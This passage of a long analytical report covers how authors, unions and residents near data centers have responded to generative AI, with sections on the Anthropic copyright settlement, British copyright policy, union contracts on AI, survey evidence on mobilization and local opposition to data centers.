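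Class actions largely solve Olson's problem. Most authors in the class did not have to contribute money or even know about the case, and the lawyers worked in the hope of a share of the proceeds. To find the owners, the settlement administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential class members, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). By the final ruling on July 20, 2026, owners had claimed about 91 percent of more than 482,000 books, as reported in the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

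The court cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million. Ignoring other costs, that leaves

($1,500 million − $102 million) ÷ (0.91 × 482,000) ≈ $3,200

for each claimed book. An author who shared this equally with a publisher would get $1,600.

Some authors objected that the settlement was too small, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work. For 482,000 books, the maximum would come to more than $72 billion, and the minimum of $750 per book to about $360 million. The judge answered that a trial could have left the authors with nothing, and that courts might have struck down a very large award. That defense is reasonable, but Anthropic could easily afford the settlement. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, more than a hundred times what it had agreed to pay.

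The settlement paid for piracy, not for training without consent. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, except any it is legally required to keep as evidence, but it does not have to withdraw any model. The Associated Press said the company had trained Claude on the pirated books, whereas Anthropic told the court that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that Alsup's ruling still allows companies to train on books they acquire lawfully. Under that ruling, a developer could buy one copy of a novel and train on it without the novelist's permission.

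Authors can still sue Anthropic over anything it does in the future and over what its models produce. The settlement sets no precedent for other companies.

### Courts that have not decided

In November 2026, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* reported that American courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. In June 2025, Meta won a case brought by thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the judge considered Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed strong evidence that it harmed the market for their books, and they had offered none.

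Authors suing OpenAI have tried to fill that gap with a theory called market dilution, which holds that a flood of AI-written books can reduce sales of human-written ones without copying them. The two sides finished their written arguments in November 2026, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

Authors disagree about this theory. The Authors Alliance, a group that favors wider access to books, filed a brief against it. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) sets out the group's argument that writers also build on existing works, and that a rule made for AI would eventually apply to them. For example, a parody or a study guide might compete with the work it draws on.

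The illustrators' case has moved most slowly. They sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 and later added Runway. The main hearing is scheduled for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), and the court has not set a trial date. The artists themselves asked for the latest extension. By the hearing, Stable Diffusion will have been public for five years, and nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded.

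Other rulings give creators some encouragement. An American appeals court ruled in 2026 against a startup that had used a competitor's legal materials to build a research tool, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). An adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable if its Gemini model reproduces news articles. American plaintiffs filed eight more AI copyright suits in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

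### Britain's copyright campaign

British creators had a chance to object that American ones lacked, because their government announced a change to the law before making it. In December 2024 it proposed to let AI developers copy any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the plan. More than 1,000 musicians put their names to an album of recordings of empty studios, and Elton John and Paul McCartney publicly criticized the government.

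The government received 11,520 responses to its consultation, and only 3 percent supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Most responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, and many used template letters, so the result does not measure public opinion. It does show that campaigners could get thousands of people to write in, while supporters of the plan could not.

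Campaigners also had allies in Parliament. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add copyright protections to a data bill, and the House of Commons kept removing them. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes the compromise that ended the standoff, in which the government promised to publish a report on copyright and AI. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 18, says the opt-out plan is no longer the government's preferred option.

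The creators had blocked a new rule but had not won the law they also wanted, which would make developers disclose which works they had used. Phelan started a petition for such a law, *Protect creators' rights*, and in August 2026 the government replied that it was still considering what role transparency should play. In October the chair of the Commons committee that covers the arts wrote to ask which minister was responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). This fits Kriesi's expectation that challengers often find it easier to stop a policy than to get one adopted.

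Their victory may also protect them less than it seems to. As the government's report points out, developers often train their models in countries with more permissive laws. The stock photograph company Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It lost its remaining copyright claim in November 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal.

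Supporters of the original plan argued that an exception would help British companies and researchers develop AI. The government found the evidence too uncertain to say how much investment a change would attract. That weakens the case for hurrying, but the supporters may still be right.

### Which demands came in time?

| Demand | State of the decision when workers organized | Result by late 2026 |
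| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent to past training | Developers had already copied the works | Compensation for some pirated books; no model withdrawn in the cases above |
| Consent to future training | Partly open | Some paid licenses; British exception blocked; American law unsettled |
| Full credit and pay when studios use AI scripts | Studios had barely begun | Won in 2023 and kept in 2026 |
| Control over digital replicas | Early use | Consent and payment |
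| Limits on synthetic performers | Largely hypothetical | Bargaining and arbitration |
| Protection for freelancers' commissions | Thousands of separate clients decide | Almost nothing |

Creative workers were demanding consent for training that had already happened. Organizing faster after the first releases would not have helped much, because developers had copied the work before then. To campaign earlier, people would have had to know what developers were collecting and guess what it would make possible, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

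But acting late hurts people less under copyright law than in most disputes over technology. A company that has copied a book illegally can owe damages years afterward, whereas neighbors of a finished power plant may find that nobody will pay to undo it. If American courts eventually reject the fair use defense, the damages could be large enough to force developers to negotiate with everyone whose work they used. For now, creative workers are seeking compensation because their demand for consent came late.

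Future training is still open to negotiation because developers want new material. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year license that would let an AI company train on their work. The authors could refuse, but the company already had other books to train on, so a refusal would probably have made little difference to it.

The unions made their workplace demands in time. Studios were only beginning to use generative AI in 2023 and still needed writers and actors for nearly everything they made, so they had a reason to accept conditions on its use. The resulting rules protect the pay and credit of people who get hired, but they do not require studios to make a certain number of shows or employ a certain number of actors. They also do not bind companies that have no union contract.

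Small nonunion producers could become the larger problem. If audiences come to accept films that these companies make mostly with AI, a strike against the big studios will lose those studios viewers but won't stop production elsewhere. Theater musicians lost their bargaining power in much the same way when audiences accepted recorded sound. The writers and actors next bargain in 2030, when they will learn how much power they still have.

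## Why have most workers exposed to AI not organized against it?

An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI systems can do or speed up. Programmers, office clerks and customer service agents are highly exposed, and roofers are not. Exposure does not necessarily lead to job loss. Software that does a third of a clerk's tasks may give the clerk more time for the rest, or let an employer manage with fewer clerks.

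Hollywood's writers and actors struck partly over AI in 2023, but most other exposed workers have taken no similar action. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, observes that the most visible opposition in the United States has come from people who live near proposed data centers. Nearly all the workers who have acted did so through a union.

### What unions have asked for and won

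| Workers | Action | Demand on AI or automation | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dockworkers, U.S. East and Gulf Coasts | Strike, October 2024 | No automated terminals | Contract bars fully automated equipment |
| Nurses, New York City | Strike, early 2026 | Limits on AI in hospitals | Safeguards in new contracts |
| Truck drivers, California | Lobbying, 2023 and 2024 | A person in every heavy self-driving truck | Governor vetoed both bills |
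| Video game testers, ZeniMax | Bargaining, 2023 | Notice and a right to bargain | Won |
| Journalists, *Seattle Times* | Picket, September 2026 | No newsroom job lost to AI | A promise covering some jobs |
| Journalists, Reuters | Strike vote, November 2026 | Limits on AI | Tentative contract |
| Clerical staff, Yale | Grievance and rally, 2026 | Notice before new technology | Unresolved in October |

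About 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and their union reached an agreement on automation the following January. It lets employers add partly automated cranes if they also create union jobs, but bars equipment that works without any human involvement. Like the West Coast dockworkers in 1960, these workers controlled a bottleneck. But their dispute was about cranes, and it would have happened without generative AI.

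Hospitals can't run for long without nurses either. Nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at New York hospitals in January 2026, mainly over staffing, safety and health benefits. Their new contracts also include safeguards on AI. Nurses' unions usually argue that AI endangers patients, which gives the public a reason to support them.

Truck drivers have had less success. The Teamsters union has focused on passing laws to limit automation and faces major political obstacles, according to The Star's *US labour unions fight to contain AI disruption* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The drivers had acted early, before the state allowed companies to run such trucks. However, a union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so the drivers needed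 a law to reach the companies developing the trucks, and the governor could veto that law.

In 2025 Newsom also vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. Its sponsor had warned that employers would fire people without sufficient cause. Rob Atkinson, who heads a technology policy group, argued in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that union efforts to limit AI would slow wage growth, and that unions should instead push for better programs for displaced workers. His objection is stronger against a demand to keep machines out than against this bill, which mostly concerned who decides whether to fire someone.

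Journalists have bargained over AI at several news organizations. Unionized staff at the *New York Times* rallied on May 20, 2026, for AI protections, health care, hybrid work and higher pay (Smith, 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). In September they planned a protest outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

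The *Seattle Times* agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*, reports that the union wanted the same guarantee for everyone in the newsroom, including copy editors and photographers. An employer gives up little by promising not to automate work that it wants people to do anyway. Copy editors, who may have more to fear from AI, did not get the guarantee.

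Reuters journalists came closest to a strike. They had bargained for more than a year and filed five charges against management with the National Labor Relations Board, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). On November 16, nearly 96 percent of the almost 300 people in the unit voted, and 94 percent of those voters authorized a strike (Labor Heritage Foundation's *Unionized Journalists At Reuters Overwhelmingly Authorize Strike* (2026)). Three weeks later they had a tentative contract, which includes limits on AI, according to Lindsay's *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (2026).

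Workers without a union have to form one before they can bargain over AI. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes how about 300 video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, unionized in January 2023. By December they had won a promise of notice when AI might affect their work, and the right to bargain over it. Microsoft had agreed beforehand not to fight the union, which few technology companies have done.

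Union leaders think they are behind. Sixty-five unions with more than 15 million members met for the first time since 2022 at a conference of the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation. NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can’t Keep Up With AI* quotes Gwen Mills, president of the hotel and restaurant workers' union, as saying that everyone trying to limit AI was "behind the curve".

### Yale's "passive automation"

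Nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University belong to Local 34, a branch of Mills's union. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026), an article in a newspaper aligned with the labor movement, reports their complaint that AI is removing jobs there without anyone being fired. Yale committed $150 million to AI in August 2024 and launched Clarity, its own interface to several chatbots, later that year. The union says managers now leave jobs empty when people quit or retire, which it calls passive automation. One member said she was doing work that used to take three people.

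An invented example shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose an employer has 4,000 staff, 8 percent leave each year, and it fills half of the vacancies. Staff numbers then fall by 4 percent a year, and after five years there are

4,000 × 0.96⁵ ≈ 3,260

The employer has cut about 740 jobs without layoffs, so workers have no announcement to protest and no list of people who lost their jobs. Those who remain notice only that they have more work. New York's printers agreed to similar cuts, but in return for guaranteed jobs.

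Local 34's membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025 and then dropped sharply, though AI may not be the main reason. Yale paused hiring that summer because it expected a higher tax on its endowment, and a hiring pause has the same effect on union membership as passive automation.

The union's 2022 agreement with Yale requires 90 days' notice before the university introduces technology that could substantially change members' work. Such notice gives workers a chance to bargain early. The union says it never received the notice and has filed a grievance, which may go to an arbitrator. Yale says using AI is voluntary, so the case may depend on whether a tool that nobody officially has to use can still substantially change the job. Thousands of people joined a rally for new contracts on October 14, 2026, almost two years after Clarity appeared.

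### European agreements

European unions have more formal opportunities to discuss technology. A 1983 Belgian agreement, for example, requires employers who decide to invest in technology with major effects on jobs to explain it in writing and consult employee representatives.

Collective agreements on AI were uncommon at first. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) reports that 20 percent of service-sector unions in one survey had an agreement that addressed AI, and 42 percent were discussing or negotiating one. UNI Europa (2024), a federation of service workers' unions, ran the survey among representatives of 148 affiliates in 32 countries, so 20 percent is about 30 unions. The federation collected the answers in 2023, according to WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), and has since found many more agreements in Spain and Italy.

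Birte Dedden of UNI Europa told WageIndicator that the new Italian agreements are unusually specific. They name particular tools, such as AI agents in call centers, and set rules for them. Denmark's 2024 Hilfr2 agreement covers cleaners who get their work through an app. It makes them all employees and requires the company to explain and justify algorithmic decisions, which cleaners can challenge through the ordinary system for labor disputes.

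These terms govern how AI is used, and few of the agreements try to prevent its use. In Ireland, public service unions agreed to cooperate with the introduction of AI. There is little alarm about AI, and it is mainly about jobs. In France, 34.7 percent of the company agreements that mentioned AI between 2017 and 2024 also dealt with employment, compared with 3.9 percent of all company agreements.

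A lack of money limits what unions can do with these opportunities. Euronews (2025) reports that unions can't afford to hire experts on algorithms. A union that gets a written description of a new system may not be able to tell how it will affect its members.

### Unions on both sides of the data center boom

Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that leaders of many of the largest American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 to denounce "AI oligarchs". But they asked only that companies introduce AI fairly and give workers a say. The AFL-CIO and unions of teachers and communications workers also signed a letter to Congress asking for federal protections for workers, which was posted by the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions. Unions mostly agree on the terms for introducing AI but disagree about whether to slow construction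 of the data centers it runs on.

Construction workers have good reason to want data center construction to continue. Mills Rodrigo reports that private spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centers, fell by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. In Northern Virginia, an electricians' local has been able to take on hundreds of new apprentices. In March, a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI. In April, it announced a labor agreement to build a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Michigan.

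In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would pause data center construction nationally. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support the bill, while many construction unions oppose any such pause. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, does not support a national pause, although she appeared at an event where Sanders promoted one. Arria also describes ordinary members resisting union leaders who embrace AI.

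The disagreement became public in August, when Don Slaiman, of the Virginia electricians' local, argued in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films and banking online should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union, replied in *The Guardian* in September that labor should unite against the centers because of the technology they make possible.

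A labor federation can end up on the builders' side even when office workers have more to lose. Suppose that data centers bring 100,000 building workers an extra $10,000 a year each, or $1 billion in all. Suppose also that 2 million office workers each face a 2 percent risk of losing $40,000, an expected loss of $800 each and $1.6 billion in all. If every building worker belongs to a union but only one office worker in 20 does, the federation's own office workers stand to lose

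0.05 × $1.6 billion = $80 million

which is less than a tenth of what its building workers gain. Each builder also has more than twelve times as much at stake as each office worker, and can see the benefit in this month's paycheck.

Electricians may have more power over AI's growth than any other workers, because data centers can't open without them, but they are also among the workers with the least reason to use that power. Even if they wanted to help the office workers exposed to AI, American law generally bars a union from striking one employer to put pressure on another. The building trades could still use their partnerships with AI companies to ask for concessions on office jobs, but they would have to give up something of their own in return.

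### From fear to a signature

Divisions among leaders matter more because members are not demanding action. Many people say they want something done about AI, but far fewer do anything when they have the chance. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the comparison group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

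The researchers also offered people a choice of three petitions on Change.org. One called for promoting the technology, another for protecting workers from it, and a third for both. Almost 43 percent of people said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they got a link to the real petition, and only about 3 percent of the sample signed. Of those who signed, 36 percent chose the petition that called only for protection, so the share of the whole sample that signed it was

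0.03 × 0.36 ≈ 1 percent

Some people may have lost interest before they reached the link, and a petition signed by 3 percent of a country's adults would be enormous. But these people had the link in front of them and had just spent several minutes thinking about AI, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary life.

To test whether political messages could close the gap, the researchers randomly assigned people to read either a made-up politician's statement about AI or nothing. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

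| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Said they would sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |

The pessimistic statement made people want more government action, but it did not make them more willing to sign anything. The paper's subtitle, that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, is too strong because only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect. The researchers could not match the real signatures to the statements people had read, so the effects on mobilization are based on what people said they would do. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

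A 2026 study by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs suggests that fear can even discourage action. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes their survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI was destroying jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged. Because general unhappiness could explain all of these attitudes, the researchers also ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labor, and others that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement had less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. The differences were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they may still be small.

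The two sets of experiments partly conflict. Battiston and colleagues found that good news about AI made people less willing to act and bad news had no effect, while Granulo and his coauthors found that people were less willing to act after bad news than after good news. The difference may be because signing a petition takes less time and confidence than joining a debate on technology policy. Neither result supports the idea that warning people about job losses is enough to mobilize them.

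A threat to their own jobs may affect workers more than a general warning. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of AI doing the most common core task of their own occupation. The videos changed their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistributing income.

### Many exposed workers expect to gain

Some exposed workers may stay quiet because they expect to gain, like those in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. There is good evidence that many once saw AI this way. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks and encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT. Those who used it were no more likely to think their jobs were at risk. They also liked AI better and were less likely to want government limits on it, although they became more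 supportive of generous social policies. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so these were early enthusiasts, and they were using a far weaker system than those of 2026.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, finds that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects, and are less likely than others to support redistribution or left-wing parties. Workers in an EU survey also reported largely positive experiences with AI tools (European Commission, *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools*, 2025).

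It is hard to organize workers against a tool that makes their jobs easier. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, summarizes a study of 5,172 customer support agents at one company. An AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced, and fewer agents quit. Yet the same tool could let the company handle its calls with about 13 percent fewer agents.

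Some places have also gained jobs. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared American counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They estimate that an increase of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of vacancies for AI jobs raised the vote for the Democrats, who then held the White House, by 3.4 points. That effect is surprisingly large for so few jobs, and other features of booming counties may explain part of it. But it gives no sign of a backlash where employers were adopting AI.

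*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, they put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among those who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who did not. Among users, each extra ten hours a week with AI was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in similar occupations. Heavy users may worry more because they are learning what the software can do, but people whose jobs were already in danger may also be the ones using it most.

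The average hides a wide split. Forty percent of AI users and 53 percent of the others put their chance of losing their job to AI below 5 percent. Suppose half of all workers put it at 2 percent. For the overall average to reach 20, the other half must average *x* percent, where

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × *x* = 20, so *x* = 38

Many American workers feel that their jobs are almost safe, but they work alongside others who think they could well be out of a job by 2028. A union that wants both groups to strike over AI has to persuade the workers who feel safe that their worried coworkers are right.

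### Losses that are hard to see

Hartley and colleagues also looked for job losses by comparing occupations with different exposure to AI before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In occupations where they expected AI use to be ten percentage points higher, job advertisements fell 2.7 percent more. That difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than about 8 percent. They found no significant rise in job losses.

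One alternative measure of exposure, based on how people actually use Anthropic's models, did show a significant fall of 11 percent in job advertisements. The researchers distrust this result because companies already cutting back may turn to AI to save money. Their data on advertisements end in February 2025 and those on layoffs late that year, so they do not capture the effects of much stronger models in 2026.

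Companies' own statements provide another measure. Employers have cited AI in the layoffs of tens of thousands of workers, according to Mills Rodrigo.

American employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in a typical month, so even 100,000 layoffs attributed to AI would be only about 6 percent of one month's total. Some companies probably blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which inflates such counts, but the counts also miss jobs lost through passive automation. Whatever the true number, the losses are scattered over many workplaces, while the gains from building data centers are in one industry with strong unions.

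The losses measured so far are small, which explains why there has been no trigger event on the scale of Three Mile Island. This does not fully explain the lack of organizing, because people act on what they expect, and millions of workers already expect to lose their jobs. The workers who have probably lost the most so far are also badly placed to protest. Hartley and colleagues cite several studies that find AI has reduced work for young and entry-level workers. Someone who can't find a first job has no coworkers to organize and often can't tell whether AI is the reason.

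Workers may also blame something other than AI. Antoniades and colleagues cite research showing that people who feel insecure still blame trade and immigration more than automation.

### Is the shortage of unions the main reason?

Only about 10 percent of American employees, and about 6 percent of those in the private sector, belong to a union. In finance and in professional and technical services, where exposure to AI is high, the share is below 2 percent. Law and employer resistance partly explain these low rates. Futurism cites an Economic Policy Institute estimate that more than 50 million American workers wanted union representation in 2025 but could not get it.

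The shortage of unions best explains which workers have acted and which have not. Reporters at Reuters and clerks at Yale have bargained over AI, while equally exposed staff at banks and law firms mostly have not. The shortage explains less about how existing unions behave. Irish public service unions and American teachers' unions chose to cooperate, and most European service unions had no agreement on AI in 2023, although their legal position was stronger. Many unions also wait until a contract is up for renewal to take up AI, as Hollywood's did.

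Fatalism is harder to test. The results from Granulo and his coauthors fit it, since people who expect AI to replace them may conclude that politics can't help. Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's effects. But people might also withdraw because they distrust politicians or find the subject confusing. Workers who feel replaceable can still fight if they are organized. At Reuters, according to the union, managers told staff they should feel lucky to have jobs, and 94 percent of those voting authorized a strike anyway.

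Some of the other explanations fit early-career mathematicians less well. AI systems began solving famous open problems in 2026, so young mathematicians knew what had changed, roughly when, and which companies were responsible. Those who hope to make a living by proving theorems also have reason to worry.

Mathematicians should be among the first to organize if the main obstacle is uncertainty about who will lose. But nobody bargains for them over the future of their field. They have mathematical societies, but Olson thought learned societies of this kind had left professors without a lobby. Young mathematicians can also leave for jobs in finance or technology, which solves their own problem but doesn't help those who stay.

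Mathematicians also cannot put pressure on AI companies by withholding their research, because the companies could carry on even if every graduate student stopped proving theorems tomorrow. Universities still need graduate students to teach calculus, and at some universities their unions could stop the classes. But a teaching strike would put pressure on the university, which did not build the AI and cannot withdraw it. The most a university could offer is better pay or more permanent jobs for mathematicians.

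## Why have residents near data centers moved faster than workers?

AI companies need data centers, which are large buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. During 2025 and 2026, opposition to new data centers spread to almost every American state, while most workers exposed to AI took no collective action. Residents had a particular site to defend, a public hearing to attend and local officials who could turn the project down, but few office workers have anything similar.

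Workers acted first. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions, only 11 of which date from before 2025. But once residents started, they organized in far more places than workers had.

### How fast the opposition grew

Many of the published figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. The project describes its research as nonpartisan and sells its detailed reports.

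| Period | Opposition groups | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to March 2025 | 142 in 24 states | – | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | 396 by the end of the year | – | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 833 in 49 states | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 843 in 49 states | 45 | $68 billion |

(The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. For 2025, Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, gives the number of groups and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) gives the value. The 2026 figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).)

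A delayed project may still go ahead, and blocked projects accounted for only $18 billion, or 28 percent, of the $64 billion in the first report. The totals also include money that developers might never have spent, since projects fail for other reasons, such as a shortage of grid capacity. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a six-building campus after protests and petitions, but said that changes to the zoning rules had delayed construction.

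Counts of canceled projects are much smaller. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's finding that community opposition stopped 16 projects from July to September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

The number of groups barely changed in the spring of 2026, after more than doubling in the winter. Perhaps most places with a controversial project had a group by then, or the trackers had caught up with groups that already existed.

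### What residents have that office workers lack

A developer usually has to name a site and ask a local government for a permit or new zoning, so the people nearby learn that they are the ones who may lose, and often learn the date of a meeting or vote. In 15 counties, Miklian found news reports announcing when officials would meet or vote on a data center, typically 12 days ahead. People turned up or took part in 11 of the 15. Twelve days is short notice, but workers may get none, because an employer can buy new software without telling them.

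Neighbors may also have more at stake. Opponents commonly cite noise, water use, higher utility bills and lower property values. If a homeowner expects a data center to take 5 percent off the value of a $300,000 house, the loss is $15,000, almost 19 times the $800 expected loss each office worker faced in the earlier example.

The benefits of a data center are harder for neighbors to see. Construction unions support the projects for the building work, but a finished data center needs few employees. It can bring in a lot of tax revenue, unless officials have waived much of it to attract the developer.

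Local politics also makes it easy to object. Going to a council meeting takes only an evening. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents used 425 signatures per measure to force public votes on two bond measures for a data center, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). By contrast, a campaign to ban large data centers throughout Ohio needed 413,487 signatures by July 1, 2026, and *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that it fell short.

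Developers and officials can take away some of these advantages by negotiating in private. In Waterloo, Iowa, the city had promised a developer tax breaks and a site for one dollar before residents found out. They pressed the council for a pause, which it adopted seven weeks after a public radio station reported a similar pause in another county.

### Most risky projects meet little resistance

A named site and a public hearing are not usually enough to start a movement. In the study that Boudet and McAdam carried out between 2006 and 2011, all 20 communities faced a proposed energy project that posed environmental risks and required a formal federal review. McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, reports that exactly one of the 20 produced an opposition movement. The communities held 28 protests in all, and 24 of them were in that one place. Almost a third of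 the communities came to welcome their project as a source of jobs. (*To Act or Not to Act* found movements in half of its 20 communities, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a movement.)

Data centers seem to provoke more opposition than that. Miklian looked at 191 counties whose first recorded project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. In 31 of them, or 16 percent, residents had taken some recorded action by the month of the announcement. But one recorded action is much less than a movement. And even at the height of the backlash, 514 of the 703 counties with a data center project on record, or 73 percent, had no recorded restriction by October 2026.

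McAdam argues that people mobilize against a danger only if they come to see it as a threat together, and that they organize more easily through groups they already belong to. This may explain part of the difference. The energy projects drew little national attention. By 2026, however, people who heard that a data center was coming had probably read about fights elsewhere, and they could ask their council to copy another town's ordinance. Rogelberg quotes Data Center Watch as saying that in some places a rumor was enough to start organized resistance.

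The new local groups are also evidence against the prediction that existing organizations act first. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organization NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups opposed to unrestricted construction. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned $100 billion data center in Utah, has claimed that Chinese money funds national opponents, but experts told Rogelberg that there is little evidence for this and that the opposition is organic.

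### Restrictions tend to come early

Miklian's study provides the most detailed evidence on timing. It combines an inventory of 2,191 data center projects with records of 603 local restrictions in 445 counties. Most of the restrictions are moratoriums or limits on where developers can build, and 534 of the 603 were adopted in 2026.

In 33 counties, a local government adopted the first restriction in the month of the first announcement or the five months after it. Nine more counties followed in the next six months, and 12 in the second year. These counts exaggerate the rush somewhat, because many projects were announced too recently to have reached a second six months. Miklian therefore also compared monthly rates with those of other counties in the same calendar month. After an announcement, the chance of a first restriction was higher by 1.76 percentage points a month for six months, and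 by only 0.38 points a month in the following six. Over the first six months this adds up to

1 − (1 − 0.0176)⁶ ≈ 10 percent

If the announcements caused the difference, about one county in ten adopted a restriction within six months that it would not otherwise have adopted.

It is less clear that the restrictions stopped any projects. Among 898 projects with a known announcement date, 110 were in counties that adopted a restriction within six months. By October 2026, builders had started on 18 of these (16 percent), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

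Much of this gap comes from the age of the projects, since developers had announced 86 of the 110 in 2026. Suppose that restrictions have no effect at all, and that builders start on 10 percent of projects in their first year and 60 percent eventually. With 86 new projects and 24 old ones, they would still have started on only

86 × 0.10 + 24 × 0.60 = 23

of the 110, or 21 percent. After Miklian adjusted for announcement date and size, projects in counties with early restrictions were 7.9 percentage points less likely to have started. The 95 percent interval, which gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16.75 points less likely to 1.99 points more likely. It includes zero, so the restrictions may have had no effect.

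Cancellations are no clearer as evidence. Developers had canceled 24 of the 110 projects (22 percent), compared with 9 percent of the rest. But the restriction came before the cancellation in only eight of the 24 cases. It came after in ten and in the same month in six.

### How a permit application helps both sides

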